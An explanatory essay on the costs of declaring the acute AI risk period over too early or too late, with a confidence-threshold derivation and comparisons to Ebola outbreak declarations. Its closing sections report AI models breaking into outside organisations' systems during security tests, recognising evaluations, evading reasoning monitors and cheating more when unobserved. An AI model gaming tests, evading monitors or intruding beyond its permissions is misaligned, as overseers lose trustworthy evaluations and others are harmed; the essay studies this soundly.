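# Declaring the Acute AI Risk Period Over: The Costs of Acting Too Early and Too Late

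## What declaring the acute AI risk period over would mean

In writing on AI safety, the acute risk period is the time during which advanced AI could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) unless people take exceptional care. Some people who fear such a catastrophe expect the danger to end one day, for instance because researchers have learned to build very powerful AI safely. By then, governments may have adopted emergency measures, such as halting AI development, monitoring the chips that AI runs on, or putting AI projects under central control. Someone with authority would have to declare that the acute danger has passed, which would remove the justification for these measures. The declaration could come too early, while AI could still destroy or permanently disempower humanity, or too late, after years in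 which the measures did more harm than good.

The fear arises because developers train AI on examples and rewards instead of writing out its rules, so they cannot simply read off what it will aim at. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but it might be fatal in a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system could foresee attempts to correct it or switch it off and get round them. People could also misuse powerful AI deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, names loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors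 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase goes back at least to December 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, set out its view of the world's strategic situation in a fundraising post. MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run future and worked backwards, asking at each step what would most likely have to come before. It reasoned that a good future requires a stable period in which people can build up the knowledge and judgement to decide what they want, and that the acute risk period must end before this stable period can begin. If AI may cause a catastrophe within decades, people have to respond quickly, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go catastrophically badly if people made them in a hurry.

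MIRI thought that ending the danger would require a technology that reduces the risk, and that this technology would most likely come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. A careful project would build an AGI with only the capabilities it needs for a few concrete scientific and engineering tasks, since each added capability makes alignment harder. Some readers took this scenario for MIRI's own plan. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that the scenario was what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well.

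On this account, the danger ends because somebody acts to end it. MIRI warned against rushing to lock in a particular idea of the best future, meaning to make it practically impossible to undo. A declaration in MIRI's sense would therefore mean that the emergency was over, but it would leave most of the large questions open, including who should govern very powerful AI in the long run and for what purpose.

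The term also has a looser sense. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, defines the acute risk period as the part of human history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, whether through AGI or other means such as nuclear war. The period ends when humanity is technologically mature and has spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. The entry is a self-described stub and carries little authority, but its definition would end the period at a very different time from the narrower one. Nuclear weapons would keep the looser period going even if researchers solved alignment tomorrow, and a halt on AI that lasted until people lived around other stars would in practice be permanent. Emergency measures against AI therefore need the narrower sense, in which the period lasts only as long as AI in particular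 threatens an existential catastrophe.

### Fact, belief and declaration

"The acute risk period is over" can describe the state of the world, express someone's opinion of it, or serve as an official act. People easily confuse these uses, and most problems with declarations arise when the facts, the opinion and the official act don't match.

The acute risk period is defined as a state of the world in which AI could cause a catastrophe unless people take exceptional care. It ends only when the world would stay safe without that care, which nobody can observe while the care continues. If governments halted advanced AI development for ten years and no catastrophe occurred, that would be very little evidence that the danger was over, because the halt would explain the lack of a catastrophe just as well. People have to infer whether the danger is over from other evidence, such as progress in alignment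 research.

Informed people differ in how confident they are that the danger has passed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Neither thinks the danger has passed, but one could plausibly become convinced that it has years before the other, on much the same evidence.

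A declaration is an act by a body with the authority to end the emergency, and it changes what people may do. When the head of a company says that its models are safe, that statement reports a belief and lifts no restrictions. Authorities can also act against their own beliefs. A government might declare the danger over because voters are tired of the restrictions or a rival country is catching up, even though its scientists remain unconvinced. Or its officials might privately conclude that the danger has passed but say nothing because they have found the emergency powers useful. A declaration cannot make the world safe, and if it comes while the danger persists, it may bring about what people feared by allowing them to drop their precautions.

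Putting the facts against the official act gives four cases:

| | Authority declares the danger over | Authority does not declare |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger persists** | Premature declaration: precautions end while AI could still cause an existential catastrophe | Justified waiting: the measures are costly but still protect people |
| **Danger has ended** | Timely declaration: the measures end when their reason does | Overdue declaration: the costs of the measures continue without the protection |

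The two errors are declaring too early and declaring too late. The table simplifies slightly, because risk rarely falls to exactly zero. Waiting may begin to do more harm than it prevents while some danger remains, and if an authority waits past that point, its declaration is also overdue. How sure the authority should be that the danger is over before declaring depends on how bad each error is compared with the other.

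An authority can also weigh the evidence well and still declare the period over too early, or declare recklessly and happen to be right. A premature declaration may lead to a disaster that is obvious to any survivors. An overdue declaration produces no such event, so defenders of the halt can always point to the absence of a disaster while it continues.

### Lifting a halt and standing down controls

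The costs depend heavily on what the authority would be ending. The declaration would either lift a legal ban on certain AI that nobody has built or end exceptional controls on very powerful AI that already exists.

Lifland, for example, proposes a halt in which the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, so that nobody builds existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If such a deal held and researchers reached this knowledge in 2040, but governments lifted the halt only in 2045, the world would go five years without AI that it could have had safely. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that medicine learned to cure only a few years later. That forecast may well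 be too hopeful, but if it is even partly right, a great many people would die during those five years of diseases that AI could have helped cure. The halt would need inspectors and enforcement, which bring dangers of their own, but neither the enforcers nor anyone else would have a superintelligence at their disposal.

The project that MIRI imagined illustrates what delay would mean when the controls are on AI that already exists. The project has a lead in AGI, strong security, secret research and trustworthy command, and it uses its system to end the danger from everyone else's AI. If it succeeds in 2040 but keeps exclusive control until 2045, patients may not lose much, because the AI can already work on their diseases. But the delay prolongs a small group's hold on the most powerful technology in the world, at a time when no outsider is strong enough to overrule it. MIRI's requirements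 for the project, which include a commitment to the common good, concern the character and conduct of the people in charge. They don't include a rule about when those people must give up their lead.

So forgone benefits matter more when an authority lifts a halt too late, and concentrated power matters more when it stands controls down too late. The difference is one of degree, because controllers who ration access to their AI also hold back its benefits, and a halt that needs worldwide surveillance also concentrates power. The two settings can also overlap, since a government might forbid the next generation of AI while a few companies keep the present one to themselves. This is not purely hypothetical. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) say many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful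 internal models.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No country appears to have a binding halt on advanced AI. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and within nine hours the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business and the chair of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact that provides for outside evaluators. President Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Basu. On 2 December VandeHei and Allen summed up the American position as "no new laws, no real enforcement". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running with clear rules, but Congress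 has not passed it. In Britain more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government answered that this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

Some companies have voluntarily slowed down a little. OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate roughly how much these steps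 would delay the full automation of AI research. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay it by about two months. Fourteen days would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week training delay by two or three days. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last figure is somewhat too low. Still, the estimated delays are far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, more bluntly compares the 14-day promise to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

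Others object to slowing down at all. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the rules but makers of small custom models cannot. Sacks and other critics also argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In his first essay he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Lifland instead concludes from the same short lead that a slowdown long enough to matter probably needs an international agreement. If he is right, no government could lift the resulting halt alone without breaking the agreement, and declaring the acute risk period over would require the consent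 of states that distrust one another.

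## How sure to be before declaring

How much doubt an authority should accept when it declares the danger over depends on how bad it would be to declare too early or too late. The exact relationship follows from a short calculation. Health authorities face a similar problem when they declare an Ebola outbreak over.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an authority reviews the evidence once a year and has to choose between declaring now and waiting for the next review. Three quantities matter:

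- q is the probability that the danger persists.
- E is the net harm of declaring now that waiting until the next review would have averted, if the danger persists.
- L is the cost of keeping the emergency measures until that review, if the danger is in fact over.

Declaring is a mistake only if the danger persists, in which case the world ends up worse off by E than if the authority had waited. The expected loss from declaring is therefore qE. Waiting is a mistake only if the danger is over, in which case people bear another year of measures for nothing. This has a probability of 1 − q and costs L, so the expected loss from waiting is (1 − q)L. Declaring is better when

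qE < (1 − q)L.

Adding qL to both sides gives q(E + L) < L, and dividing by E + L gives the threshold:

q < L / (L + E).

The required confidence that the danger is over is 1 minus this threshold. Some illustrative ratios show how quickly it rises:

| Ratio of E to L | Declare if the probability of danger is below | Required confidence that the danger is over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
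| 100 to 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

E is the harm that waiting averts if the danger persists, minus the harm the measures themselves do in that case. E and L must be in the same unit, such as lives or money. The formula doesn't show how to convert extinction, lost medical progress and years under emergency rule into one unit, so people who accept it could still disagree about the ratio of E to L by a factor of a thousand. When E is much larger than L, the threshold is roughly L divided by E, so overestimating the ratio of E to L tenfold makes the threshold about ten times too strict.

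E also depends on whether people could undo a mistake. If they caught half of all mistaken declarations and restored the measures before any harm resulted, E would halve. At a ratio that started at 1,000 to 1, the threshold would then rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. To raise it to 9.1%, people would have to catch 99 of every 100 mistaken declarations in time. A government's promise to bring back a halt at the first sign of trouble therefore does little to justify declaring early unless the promise is extremely reliable.

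### Comparing equal stretches of time

A common mistake is to weigh human extinction against the inconvenience of one more year's delay. Extinction is so much worse that the acceptable risk comes out close to zero, so the authority waits. The comparison gives the same result every year, so the delay continues indefinitely, even though each calculation counts only one year of it.

The error is to assume that waiting one more year would avert the whole loss from extinction. Suppose a year of emergency measures causes a loss of 1 unit, a mistaken declaration causes a loss of 1,000 units, and the probability of danger is 0.5%. If E is 1,000, the threshold is 0.1% and the authority should wait. But E is that large only if the next review is certain to reveal any danger that persists. Suppose instead that the review has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing it, and that the authority will otherwise declare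 then on much the same evidence as now. Waiting then averts a twentieth of the loss, or 50 units. Subtracting the 1 unit lost to the measures during the year gives an E of 49, so the threshold is 2% and the authority should declare now.

The same reasoning can favour a longer wait. If researchers expect decisive results in three years, the right comparison is between the burden of three years of measures and the harm those results would help to avert. An annual review would miss this, because each year of waiting would look useless on its own. Critics of a halt can make the opposite mistake by adding up several decades of forgone benefits and comparing the total with the safety gained from one extra year.

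Waiting is therefore only as valuable as what people can learn or repair in the meantime. E includes what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Who decides what counts as sure enough

The scientists who advise the authority on whether the threshold has been met would have to make a moral judgement, if Rudner (1953) is right. He argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot accept a hypothesis without making one. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project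 had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values* (2000) uses Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

The standard reply is that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report that a hypothesis has a probability of, say, 97%, and let others decide what to do. This reply is attractive partly because people may use the same finding for different purposes, with different consequences if it is wrong, so no single level of confidence would suit them all. Rudner anticipated the reply and objected that a scientist who reports 97% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 97%.

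Both sides are partly right about declarations. Scientists who say "the danger is over" have chosen a ratio of E to L, perhaps without noticing. If they say so once they are 95% confident, a common convention in statistics, they are treating a mistaken declaration as 19 times as bad as a needless wait. Nobody elected them to choose that number, and it seems far too low for an existential catastrophe. They would do better to report q and let an accountable body set the threshold. But Rudner's objection still applies, because researchers must make debatable assumptions to estimate q at all. Research on the ends of outbreaks shows how much these assumptions can matter.

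### The 42-day rule

The World Health Organization (WHO) considers an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest usual time between infection and symptoms (21 days). The count normally starts when the last confirmed patient tests negative for the second time. An unnoticed infection would probably have led to a visible case within those 42 days. A further 90 days of heightened surveillance follow, as in WHO's *End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia* (2016).

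Even under a fixed rule, officials have to decide which case was the last. Uganda discharged its last Ebola patient on 16 July 2026 and declared the outbreak over only 12 days later. The health minister, Chris Baryomunsi, said the government had counted from 16 June, when the last Ugandan patient went home. The patient discharged in July was a Congolese national who had entered the country hidden in a cargo truck and, according to the minister, had no contacts there (allAfrica, *Uganda Declares End of 2026 Ebola Outbreak After 42 Days*, 2026). WHO's regional director for Africa defended the decision, saying that people should judge Uganda by how well its response had worked rather than by procedural timelines. But WHO announced the end only on 27 August, 42 days after the July discharge (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown*,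 2026).

No new case appeared in the meantime, so Uganda's early declaration turned out to be correct. The government had reason to hurry, since some officials had opposed even declaring an outbreak because they feared the economic damage. But a week after the government declared the outbreak over, the United States still had travel restrictions on Uganda, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). An early declaration saves only the part of L that the declaring authority controls or that others agree to lift.

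### Is 42 days long enough?

*Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations* (Thompson, Morgan and Jalava, 2019) used 10,000 computer simulations to estimate how often a 42-day wait would end too soon. In the model, some infectious people report their illness and the rest spread the virus unnoticed. The researchers ran each simulation past the last reported case to check whether hidden infections remained. If health workers detected every infectious person, a 42-day wait gave more than 97% confidence that the outbreak was over. If they detected only 40%, an estimate for Liberia, confidence fell to 84%. Reaching 95% confidence then took 62 days, and 99% took 88.

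Under the threshold formula, declaring at 84% confidence is better than waiting only if a mistaken declaration is at most about five times as bad as a needless further wait. Waiting also brings diminishing returns. Extending the wait from 42 to 62 days cuts the remaining risk by 11 percentage points, but the next 26 days cut it by only 4. Better surveillance can replace some of the waiting. Thompson and colleagues calculated that if health workers detected 79% of infectious people, 42 days would be enough for 95% confidence.

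Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, were much more pessimistic. They simulated outbreaks under many combinations of assumptions about how many people each patient infects as the outbreak declines, how unevenly patients spread the virus, how many cases go unreported and how well hospitals isolate patients. In most scenarios, the 42-day rule gave less than 46% confidence that no further case would occur. They recommend a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient first shows symptoms, and a final one after another 90 days of enhanced surveillance. This sequence gave more than 95% confidence in most scenarios. Splitting the declaration in two also makes sense under the formula, because authorities can lift the most expensive measures at the first step, which reduces L, while keeping the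 surveillance that catches mistakes, which reduces E.

Other researchers have found that the rule makes people wait too long. In *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024) studied two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one in 2017 with 8 cases and one in 2020 with 130. They estimated that the risk of further cases when the authorities declared the outbreaks over was only 0.12% in 2017 and 0.01% in 2020. If the authorities had accepted a 1% risk, they could have declared 12 days earlier in 2017 and 23 days earlier in 2020. Thompson and colleagues also mention a study of South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, another viral disease, which concluded that officials had waited longer than necessary.

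So the same rule looks reckless in one study and overcautious in another. Much of the gap probably comes from the studies' different assumptions. Djaafara and colleagues assume that undetected patients can keep the outbreak going, whereas Hart and colleagues, like the MERS study, assume that the records contain every case. Hart and colleagues also assume that most patients infect nobody and a few infect many, which makes it more likely that a small number of infections will die out. An official who had read only one of these studies could have come away with a badly wrong value for q.

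Plank, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities*, allowed for missed and late reports and calculated the probability of no further infections if the virus spread as easily as it had before the controls began. This is the right probability to use for a declaration, because a disease kept away only by the controls may return when they end. For an Ebola outbreak of 54 cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, confidence reached 95% between 22 and 30 July, depending on the assumptions. The authorities had declared the outbreak over on 24 July, after the usual 42 days. For New Zealand's first Covid-19 outbreak, confidence reached 95% on 6 June 2020 if health workers had found 40% of infections, and on 1 June if they had found all of them. The government declared the virus eliminated on 8 June. In these two cases, the rule of thumb and the more careful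 model roughly agree.

Plank and colleagues chose 95% only as an illustration. They write that decision-makers should set the threshold based on the costs of continuing the controls and the harm additional cases would do, which is essentially the comparison between L and E. They also point out that if a few patients cause most infections, an outbreak with no visible cases is more likely to be over, but may grow very fast if it isn't. This lowers q but raises E, so an official who becomes more confident for this reason may also need a higher threshold.

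### Liberia's four declarations

WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola four times, and new cases followed each of the first three declarations. The country's first 42-day count ended on 9 May 2015, and WHO's rule then allowed a declaration. *Enhancing Ebola Virus Disease Surveillance and Prevention in Counties Without Confirmed Cases* reports that a flare-up began on 29 June, produced six confirmed cases near the capital, Monrovia, and ended on 3 September. In November three members of one family in Monrovia fell ill. In April 2016 a woman whose husband had died of Ebola brought the virus from Guinea, according to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*. WHO made the fourth declaration on 9 June 2016.

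It's not clear how much waiting longer would have helped Liberia. Under Thompson and colleagues' model, a country with surveillance as weak as Liberia's would have had to wait 88 days to be 99% sure that no unreported chain of infection remained. Waiting 88 days instead of 42 would have moved the May declaration to 24 June, still five days before the flare-up began. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus had survived in the body of someone who had recovered, a possibility that Thompson and colleagues said they had left out of their model. An official could easily have mistaken their 99% for the probability that Ebola would not come back.

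No practical waiting period would have covered the risk from survivors either. Den Boon, Marston and colleagues (2019), in *Ebola Virus Infection Associated with Transmission from Survivors*, identified 13 occasions when a survivor of the West African epidemic had probably passed on the virus, two of them more than a year after recovering. An outbreak in Guinea in 2021 seems to have come from an infection that had been dormant for about six years, according to the review *Viral RNA persistence and long-term consequences following acute infection*. If health authorities had kept all their emergency measures until this risk was gone, the measures would have lasted for years.

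WHO understood by then that danger would remain after it declared the outbreak over. *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero*, which WHO published on 14 January 2016, declared that all known chains of transmission in West Africa had stopped and warned that more flare-ups were likely. Sierra Leone confirmed a new case the next day.

The flare-ups did not undo the progress made against the epidemic, which had infected more than 28,000 people. Den Boon and colleagues found that most of the 13 transmissions led to at most one further generation of cases. Health workers isolated patients and traced their contacts every time, and they offered a vaccine at least eight times. In ten of the 13 events, the first diagnosis came only from a test after death or after other people had probably died of Ebola. Even so, health workers acted quickly enough to keep E small. Liberia's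 first three declarations were wrong in that Ebola returned, but they may well have been reasonable, because the country kept the means to correct them.

### What outbreaks have and AI lacks

Health authorities have declared many Ebola outbreaks over since the virus was discovered in 1976, and researchers learned from what happened afterward that survivors could restart an outbreak. No acute risk period from AI has ever ended, so nobody can check how often a given amount of progress in alignment research turned out to be enough, and the first mistaken declaration might leave no one to learn from it.

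Ebola also has a known incubation period, and the 42-day figure would be arbitrary without it. Nobody knows the maximum time between building a misaligned AI system and seeing it do serious harm. Such a system might behave well until people could no longer correct it. A rule for declaring the danger over after, say, five years without an incident would have no comparable basis. It would also miss any AI equivalent of the dormant infections in Ebola survivors, and nobody knows whether such cases would be the exception or the norm.

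Finally, people can count Ebola cases, and a laboratory can confirm each one. If researchers know roughly what share of cases they detect, they can work out how strongly a month without cases suggests that an outbreak is over. A halt on AI leaves no failures to count. After very powerful AI exists, people could count its smaller failures, but they would not know how these relate to the risk of a catastrophe. Ebola at least tends to return as a handful of cases, which gives health workers a chance to respond before it spreads.

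For AI, q would therefore have to come largely from expert judgement, and experts such as Amodei and Lifland already disagree. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, an authority should keep waiting if the probability of danger is 0.5% and declare if it is 0.05%, but no existing method could reliably distinguish between these two probabilities.

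## What a premature declaration could cost

A premature declaration leads to catastrophe only if the danger persists, someone then builds or releases a system that can cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody catches the error in time. The risk is the product of these three probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold.

Suppose an authority declares the danger over when there is a 5% chance that it persists. If it does persist, there is a 40% chance that someone builds or releases a dangerous system within the next ten years. If someone does, there is a 50% chance that nobody stops it in time. The probability of catastrophe is then

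0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows where each safeguard would act:

| Link in the chain | Invented probability | Safeguards that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger persists | 5% | Alignment research; independent review of the evidence before anyone declares |
| Someone builds or releases a dangerous system | 40% | Lifting restrictions in stages; licences for the largest projects; agreements between countries |
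| Nobody catches the error in time | 50% | Monitoring of chips and AI systems; trained inspectors; legal power to stop a project quickly |

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the risk, so a government that can't make its scientists more certain could still cut the risk by keeping its inspectors.

In the threshold formula, the 5% is q, and the other two links are part of E. If the danger persists, the chance of catastrophe after a declaration is 40% of 50%, or 20%, so E is at most a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe. E is somewhat smaller than that because emergency measures sometimes fail too. If secret projects would have caused a catastrophe in 2% of such cases even with those measures still in place, the declaration adds only 18 percentage points to the risk.

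The example makes the links look more separate than they are. An authority that misjudges the danger will probably also see little need for inspectors, and developers who trust its judgement will take fewer precautions. If the three probabilities were 10%, 60% and 80%, none of which looks drastically different from its original figure, the risk would be 4.8%, almost five times as high.

The second link also depends on what the authority is ending. After it lifts a halt, somebody still has to build the dangerous system, which takes time and might not work. If it removes controls on a system that already exists, that system may be released within days. With the second probability at 100%, the risk in the example rises to 2.5%.

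### Why developers would race again

A halt can partly sustain itself, because each country has less reason to race while the others hold back. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, illustrates this with two countries. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does (perhaps because you trust your own engineers more), and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect your rival to rush, rushing yourself cuts the risk from 60% to 50% and also wins you the race, but if you expect your rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which may well be more risk than winning is worth.

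Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Both cooperation and racing are stable in a stag hunt, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

A declaration changes those expectations immediately. Even a government that privately thinks the declaration premature may start racing, because it now expects everyone else to. That would be reasonable on Carlsmith's numbers, even though the risk the government faces has risen from 10% to at least 50%. A declaration by one major power might be enough to start such a race.

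Carlsmith points out that real governments may not reason like this. Some may not believe in the danger, and those governments would race regardless of what others did. Only enforcement would have kept them in the halt, and the declaration ends enforcement too.

Much of this depends on how much a single declaration permits. Carlsmith prefers restrictions that continue at every new level of AI capability, with a safety standard that developers must meet before moving to the next. He thinks it misleading to picture one long pause after which the race resumes. Under continuing restrictions, a mistaken approval would expose people only to the next level of AI. This would affect the second link in much the same way as splitting the declared end of an Ebola outbreak into a preliminary and a final declaration.

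### The overhang

During a halt on building advanced AI, factories may go on making chips and researchers may go on finding better methods. AI policy writers call the resulting gap between what developers could build and what they have built an overhang. When the halt ends, developers can close the gap very quickly.

Its size depends mainly on how fast methods improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, there would be seven and a half halvings during a five-year halt, so a developer could get about 180 times as much out of the same chips at the end as at the beginning. The factor would be about 20 at the slow end of the range and about 4,000 at the fast end.

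Progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers currently need a lot of computing power to test new methods. If methods improved at half the usual pace, the five-year factor would be about 13. But if the largest developer had also acquired four times as many chips by then, its effective computing power would still have grown more than fiftyfold. Carlsmith adds that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress instead.

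The overhang makes the second link in the chain more likely, because more developers can build dangerous systems. At the eight-month pace, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. The overhang also makes the third link more likely, because developers may skip the intermediate systems whose smaller failures would have served as a warning. Carlsmith also worries that a sudden release of built-up progress could harm a society that has had no time to adapt.

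Governments could limit the overhang by restricting chip production as well as AI development. Methods are harder to restrict because a small team can work on algorithms almost anywhere, whereas a data centre is large and expensive and uses a lot of electricity. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to prevent all such algorithmic work frightening in itself. Governments could also release the overhang gradually by raising the permitted size of AI projects a little each year. They would have to account for better methods, which allow more capable AI each year even under a fixed limit on computing power.

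Safety research can also accumulate during a halt, which is the main reason to have one. But because of the overhang, E may rise while an authority waits. If another year of halt halves q but doubles E, the expected loss from declaring is unchanged. People who call for a longer halt as a precaution tend to count the fall in q and overlook the possible rise in E.

One way to keep the overhang small is to pause late and briefly, which leaves little time for chips and methods to accumulate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that under many assumptions it would be best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. However, the potentially dangerous system already exists when a late pause begins, so safety during the pause depends on keeping that system secure.

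### Losing the means to notice and respond

During the emergency, governments would employ inspectors, track advanced chips and hold each other to agreements. Once the danger is declared over, finance ministries will question the spending, and companies will ask why they must still admit inspectors.

Rebuilding the oversight system would take much longer than closing it down. Governments can track advanced chips today partly because a few firms, including the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, dominate the supply chain. If officials stopped recording who bought the chips, they would later have to find years' worth of them, some in countries unwilling to help. They would also have to train new inspectors, and researchers would still know any methods they had discovered in the meantime.

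International agreements may be harder still to restore. Countries would again face a stag hunt, in which each will stop only if it expects the others to stop. That makes a new halt hard to start once the old one has ended, especially since the country in the lead has the most to lose by stopping. Carlsmith suggests that countries in a halt could deliberately build their approved data centres where rivals could attack them if the agreement broke down. It's hard to imagine a government keeping its most valuable infrastructure exposed this way after the danger had officially passed.

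An agreement that formally remains in force may not help much without inspectors. Carlsmith notes that the Biological Weapons Convention had no effective means of verification, and that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for many years despite it.

When monitoring lapses, people also lose the evidence that would show the declaration was wrong. Fewer inspectors file fewer reports of trouble, and the drop in reports seems to confirm that the inspectors were unnecessary.

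Even people who look hard for errors can find them late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the incidents. That search had missed some relevant records, and the company discovered the fourth incident, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened its search to some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

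A company with complete records and every reason to search them took about seven months to find one of the break-ins by its own model. Without the records, it would probably never have found it. In seven months, at the pace Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed to build a given system would fall by nearly half.

### Why good behaviour proves little

An authority that has dismissed its inspectors can still watch how AI systems behave. But the systems can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so even if very capable ones pass every safety test for years, that may not make up for weaker monitoring.

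OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports the results of the company's safety tests. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor had. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Its scores on most alignment tests were about the same as before. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads unchanged scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. His expectation is a guess, but the scores alone can't refute it.

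Anthropic looked for test awareness in its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed records of its behaviour in an automated audit, and a judge scored each record. The judge concluded that in 43% of them the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the system card for giving almost no indication of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

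A small experiment suggests that an AI system can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts AI systems to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single, rather artificial task, so it can't show how common the effect is. But on that task, an evaluator who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of about five.

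Training may encourage this kind of behaviour. Developers reward models for answers that score well, and OpenAI has published examples of a model reasoning openly about which answer would earn the best grade. A model that behaves well because it has good aims will get similar grades to one that does so because it expects to be graded, but the two may behave differently once nobody is grading them.

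Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a safe system would pass a set of tests 99% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 0.5%. If a dangerous system can recognise the tests and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 4.6%. Running more tests of the same kind helps little, because a system that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

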